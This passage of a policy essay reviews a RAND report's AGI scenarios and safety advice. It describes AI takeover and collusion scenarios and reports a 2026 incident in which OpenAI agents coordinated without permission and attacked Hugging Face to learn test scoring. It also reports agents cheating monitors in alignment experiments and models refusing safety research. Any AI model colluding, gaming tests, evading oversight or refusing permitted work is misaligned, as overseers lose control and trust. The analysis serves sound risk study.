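| Harm from a rushed AGI | Both go steadily | One races alone | Both race |
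|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 each | 7.6 for the racer, 2.8 for the other | 5 each |
| 4 points | 6 each | 5.2 for the racer, 0.4 for the other | 2 each |

When the harm is small, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and score 5, though both would score 6 if they went steadily. When the harm is larger, a country that trusts its rival to go steadily does best by going steadily too, because racing alone would reduce its score from 6 to 5.2. But a country that expects its rival to race still does better by racing, which scores 2 rather than 0.4. Cooperation is then stable, but so is racing, and the outcome depends on whether the countries trust each other.

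Abraham and her coauthors similarly find that countries tend to race when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model is deliberately simple, treating countries as the decision-makers, although companies build most leading AI, and assuming that both countries hold the same beliefs about the risks and rewards.

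In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, meaning neither country gains by changing course alone. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated rounds of play, and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because the prospect of meeting again encourages cooperation in many games. The rivalry eases only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned systems and the spread of AGI to others. These could make it rational for the two countries to cooperate on preventing proliferation.

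The results of these models depend on how dangerous AGI is, which the models can't determine. But they do suggest a better argument for talks with China than the one Pavel and colleagues give. Besides correcting misperceptions, talks can help both governments reach the same view of the risks and let each know that the other holds it. Evidence from safety research would help with this.

### What divided the participants in Two Moonshots

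Even Americans may not agree on the risks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, one of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading U.S. company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support.

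Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the U.S. advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored more aggressive action, even if that meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

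Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules for AI companies, and they wanted the government to be able to judge claims about AGI quickly. The last request is the most useful for policy, because participants had to decide whether to believe the Chinese timeline and the company's announcement, and a mistake about either could lead to a needless confrontation. Pavel and colleagues don't include building this ability among their three actions, but CNAS does in its advice to track AGI inputs and performance.

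### Chinese export controls and the diplomacy of 2026

China restricts exports of AI technology too. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what each user of an app sees, to its list of controlled exports. Pavel and colleagues discuss export controls mostly as an American tool, though in the Cold War 2 scenario both countries try to withhold resources.

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, as CNAS notes. At a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to a dialogue that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which also promise a direct channel for communicating about AI incidents.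 The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese statement calls it AI.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans before a further summit in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the countries to keep competing while working together to reduce risks, and the dialogue was to include sharing methods for testing AI. Official talks go further than the unofficial ones Pavel and colleagues suggested, because officials can exchange warnings during a crisis and make commitments for their governments. An incident channel would be most useful in the Cold War 2 scenario, where an accident or a misread signal could start a fight. It would do less in the Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario unless the two governments also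 used it to discuss chips and Taiwan.

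## Safety, alignment and loss of control

Pavel and colleagues write that the challenge of alignment "underlies all scenarios", including those in which geopolitics goes well for the United States, and they describe it as independent of their geopolitical and market assumptions. By that reasoning, the United States could have the best researchers, the most chips, loyal allies and better relations with China, and still build systems it can't control. But the challenge isn't fully independent of those assumptions, because in one of their scenarios competition leads companies to rush ahead without proper safeguards.

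The two futures that favor the United States avoid the problem by assuming that alignment succeeds, and the report doesn't explain how. The Authoritarian Advantage future similarly assumes that AGI is "inherently loyal", which no developer knows how to guarantee.

The report advises that safety and alignment protocols "may be necessary" on any path, but it doesn't specify what a protocol is. It could be a training method, a test that a company runs before releasing a model, or a legal requirement. As with the other two actions, the report doesn't assign the work to an agency or propose a budget. It also doesn't set a test that a system should pass or a capability level at which stricter rules should begin. The interviewees sounded more worried than the report's advice suggests. Some compared the loss of human control to the nuclear threat and thought superintelligence would increase the danger.

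### The AGI Coup

The AGI Coup is the future in which alignment fails outright. A few rich companies race to build AGI and use it for chip design, software and AI research, which soon leads to superhuman systems. Militaries come to depend on these systems too, and anyone who moves carefully falls behind. The companies' rushed safeguards fail, and the AGIs begin to coordinate to pursue their own goals. By the time people notice the misbehavior, they rely on the systems too heavily to switch them off.

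The report lists four assumptions behind this story. One is that capable AIs can acquire goals that nobody intended. The report cites experiments in which systems trained by reward learned the wrong goal, much like the coin-collecting agent described earlier. It also cites theoretical results suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agents would seek power. The intuition is that gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. The experiments show that systems can learn the wrong goal, but a game-playing agent with the wrong goal is far from a system that aims to run a country.

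The report also assumes that human oversight and technical safeguards won't catch the problem. It cites automation bias, the tendency of people who should be checking a machine to defer to it instead. This happens more often when decisions are rushed or the machine's answer is hard to verify, and both conditions would be common with AGI. Some companies also plan to use AI systems to design and supervise more advanced ones, which one developer called "making the AI do our homework". This might produce steadily more reliable systems, but errors could also compound from one generation to the next. The report adds that engineers devised many safety measures for nuclear reactors, airliners and cars only after serious accidents, an approach that is tolerable when society can recover from the accident.

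The next assumption, collusion, had little evidence behind it in July 2025. That evidence consisted of studies of AI systems cooperating and some early work suggesting that language models could collude, and the authors acknowledged that their scenario went well beyond both. A year later the evidence was much stronger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research.

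The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, so the attack was not an attempt to seize power. But it shows that large numbers of agents can work together against their developer's wishes, which was the most speculative part of the collusion assumption. It also supports the assumption about weak oversight. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

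Finally, the RAND report assumes that misaligned AGIs working together could overthrow governments. It calls this possibility "difficult to assess" because it depends on what the systems can do, what safeguards surround sensitive operations, and how well states can monitor and defend key resources. The report suggests that a takeover by military AIs might resemble an ordinary military coup, but it warns that human examples are a limited guide and doesn't try to describe how a takeover would happen. The 2026 evidence doesn't settle the question either. Governments could still act on two of the three factors by deciding which military systems AI may operate and by improving the defenses around power grids and communications, but the report's conclusion mentions neither measure.

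### Handing over control willingly

The report also describes a milder route to loss of control that doesn't require AGIs to collude. People might give AGI authority over more and more of society because it does the work more efficiently, and misaligned systems could then use their positions to pursue their own interests. The report calls this "highly speculative".

It seems less speculative than the coup, since it requires no conspiracy or battle with a government. Each step could look sensible to the people taking it. A hospital or tax office that lets AI make routine decisions may serve the public better, and competitors will feel pressure to follow. The harm appears only later, when nobody remembers how to do the work or has the authority to take it back.

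Ordinary safety protocols would only partly help with this, because a system could pass every test when people adopt it. Governments would also need rules about which decisions people must make themselves, and would need to maintain enough human expertise to reverse the decisions left to AI systems. The RAND report doesn't discuss such rules.

### Using AI for safety research

Researchers have begun testing the idea of having AI do AI safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five AI agents to work on ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose a training method, try it on a small model and use the score to plan its next attempt.

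The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also improved results on tests that the agents had never seen and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

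The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it, while the winning AI method was the best of roughly 150, so luck inflated its score. An agent costs about $4 an hour against $150 for a researcher, and that difference is harder to dismiss.

Chen and colleagues' monitors also detected agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs. Some agents built training data that imitated the test, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The rate is low, but it excludes any cheating the monitors missed. This is a small version of the problem Pavel and colleagues feared, in which errors by the AI doing safety work pass into the next system.

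Anthropic, the AI company where Kirchner works, calls the results "early positive signals" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. It cautions that the tests are only proxies for real-world misbehavior and that the researchers did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

All ten failures already had public tests, which gave the agents a score to improve. Much safety research has no such score, so somebody has to judge whether an idea is good. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two safety research proposals and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. Experts can be wrong, so the model may have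 been right in some of the disagreements, but a lab would be unwise to let it choose its research program.

More troublingly, an AI might deliberately sabotage the safety research it was helping with. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage, although two often refused to take part in safety-related research. This is reassuring about those models, which are now about a year old, but it is weaker evidence about the much more capable systems in The AGI Coup, which would be better at hiding sabotage.

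The sensible way to use these results is to divide the labor as Chen and colleagues propose. People choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine what the agents find. A safety protocol could require this division of labor today. Its weak point would be the reviewers, who might come to trust the agents' work simply because it is usually good.

### The Wild Frontier

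Better safety methods help only if developers use them. In the Wild Frontier scenario, AGI is cheap and easy to build, and many developers don't use them. Export controls fail, and powerful models spread because their owners publish them or others steal them. The leading developers try to control superintelligence, but less careful groups build it too. People give AGI tasks too complicated for human evaluators to check, and some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure. Governments run short of resources because they have to deal with criminals, hostile states and sudden automation at once.

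The 2025 RAND report argues that safety standards fragment as the number of developers grows. Some developers will follow them, others will follow only parts or ignore them, and competition rewards those who skip steps. The report compares the situation to the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem possible that many more countries would build the bomb. Far fewer did than people feared, but that is only mildly comforting, because a bomb requires scarce material and an industrial program, while anyone with the right hardware can run a copied model.

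Since reckless developers can ignore safety protocols, officials would also have to protect the likely targets.

### The Corked Bottle

The Corked Bottle presents a more hopeful view of governments. An AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, frightens them into agreeing to a treaty that restricts AGI. The treaty lets international monitors into data centers, similar to the inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It keeps AGI away from criminals and other groups, partly because AGI remains expensive to build.

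In this scenario, the United States and China both sign the treaty and both evade it. Inspections are patchy, so each side watches the other for sudden scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. Each also fears that its own AGI is unreliable, but neither wants to be without it. The report describes a prisoner's dilemma that is stable for now but could lead to mutual destruction. Even so, the treaty significantly slows development, and safety researchers would benefit from the extra time.

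The scenario depends on a warning early and alarming enough to make rivals cooperate. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partially tested that condition. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company then investigated why its safeguards had failed and had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check its main findings. It also worked with METR and Redwood on an outside assessment, according to the report. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The US and Chinese governments had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, a much weaker measure than the treaty in the scenario.

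An accident with limited damage therefore seems to lead to investigations and lawsuits before treaties. The scenario is still possible, because the agents attacked a technology company and not a power grid, and a disaster that killed people might have a very different effect. But governments can respond to a warning only if someone notices it, and OpenAI didn't notice this attack while it was under way.

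### More concrete advice

Pavel and colleagues had more to say about safety in their much shorter 2023 paper. Its central idea was resilience, which they considered most critical in biosecurity, where AI might help someone design a dangerous virus. They also wanted stronger cyber defenses, democratic institutions that could withstand manipulation, and emergency plans for a wide range of threats. Governments could do this by expanding existing agencies such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks and utilities.

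The 2025 RAND report on AGI and national power proposed uniform liability rules to clarify when developers must pay for harm involving AI, requirements for assessing AI, and possible limits on spreading the most capable models. Governments would also work with leading companies on forecasting tools, war games and plans for AI catastrophes.

Liability rules would be useful after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where the developer is known and can pay. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The rules would do little about an anonymous group in The Wild Frontier, or about a catastrophe that costs more than any company owns. Resilience covers those cases better because it works no matter who built the system. Oddly, the 2025 report drops resilience from its recommended actions, even though it includes a scenario about uncontrolled spread.

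Robot Insurgency, another of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, produced even more practical ideas. Predd and colleagues, including Gregory Smith, described four runs of it in October 2025. The exercise begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants must advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

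Participants found that the best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A wrong guess could therefore start a confrontation with the country whose help the United States most needed. They asked for three main capabilities:

- **Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks.** Officials would need to work out who was responsible, how a model behaved and how to counter it. Most of the necessary talent is in private companies, so the government might need partnerships with them.
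- **Resilient infrastructure.** Participants wanted backup systems for essential services and secure communications that would still work after a large attack.
- **A detailed response plan.** It would cover how to find, track and shut down compromised systems, including robots.

Participants in all four runs also wanted a back channel to China for this kind of threat. They identified steps that make sense whoever the attacker is, such as hardening military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

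The exercise provides limited evidence. Current or former government officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The designers also assumed that the AI had already escaped, so participants said much more about surviving a loss of control than about preventing one. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. The idea of putting shutdown switches in millions of products raised concerns about security and civil rights, and participants disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Still, the three capabilities are specific enough for an official to turn into budgets and assignments, unlike the sentence about protocols.

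The gradual handover of power needs a different remedy. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, the March 2026 paper by Predd and colleagues, argues that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside it, and if competing powers have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. According to Fudan University's introduction to a Chinese translation, Predd and colleagues see some common ground here because neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose the ability to decide its own future.

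This is a better basis for cooperation than a general appeal to safety, because even a government that cares only about its own power has a reason not to lose it to machines. But the idea of meaningful agency is vague. An official who signs whatever an AI recommends has formal authority but no real control, and a usable rule would have to distinguish such a signature from an actual decision.

### Should the report have said more?

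There are decent reasons for keeping the safety advice short. Pavel and colleagues were writing about the balance of power, not how to build AI. Safety methods also change quickly, so a detailed protocol from July 2025 might have been out of date by the time Chen and colleagues published their results. *Robot Insurgency* goes further and predicts that U.S. policy on AGI will develop mostly through crises, because the effects are too uncertain to settle in advance. RAND also has a separate center for this work, the *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, which describes research and games that examine possible policies for governments and companies.

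But *Robot Insurgency* concludes from the same uncertainty that governments should write contingency plans now. CNAS (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty does not excuse policymakers from taking precautions against the worst outcomes. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) describes a meeting where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND and elsewhere discussed warning signs of more autonomous AI and "no-regrets" steps against risks including loss of control.

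The case against brevity is stronger, because the RAND report could have been specific without predicting any technology. Its discussion of automation bias implies that people who check AI decisions need enough time and an independent way to verify them. Its examples of reactors and seatbelts imply that developers should have to report serious accidents and let outsiders investigate. Two more sentences would have covered both points. The second point would have been useful a year later, when METR's investigators could study the agents' records because OpenAI chose to invite them.
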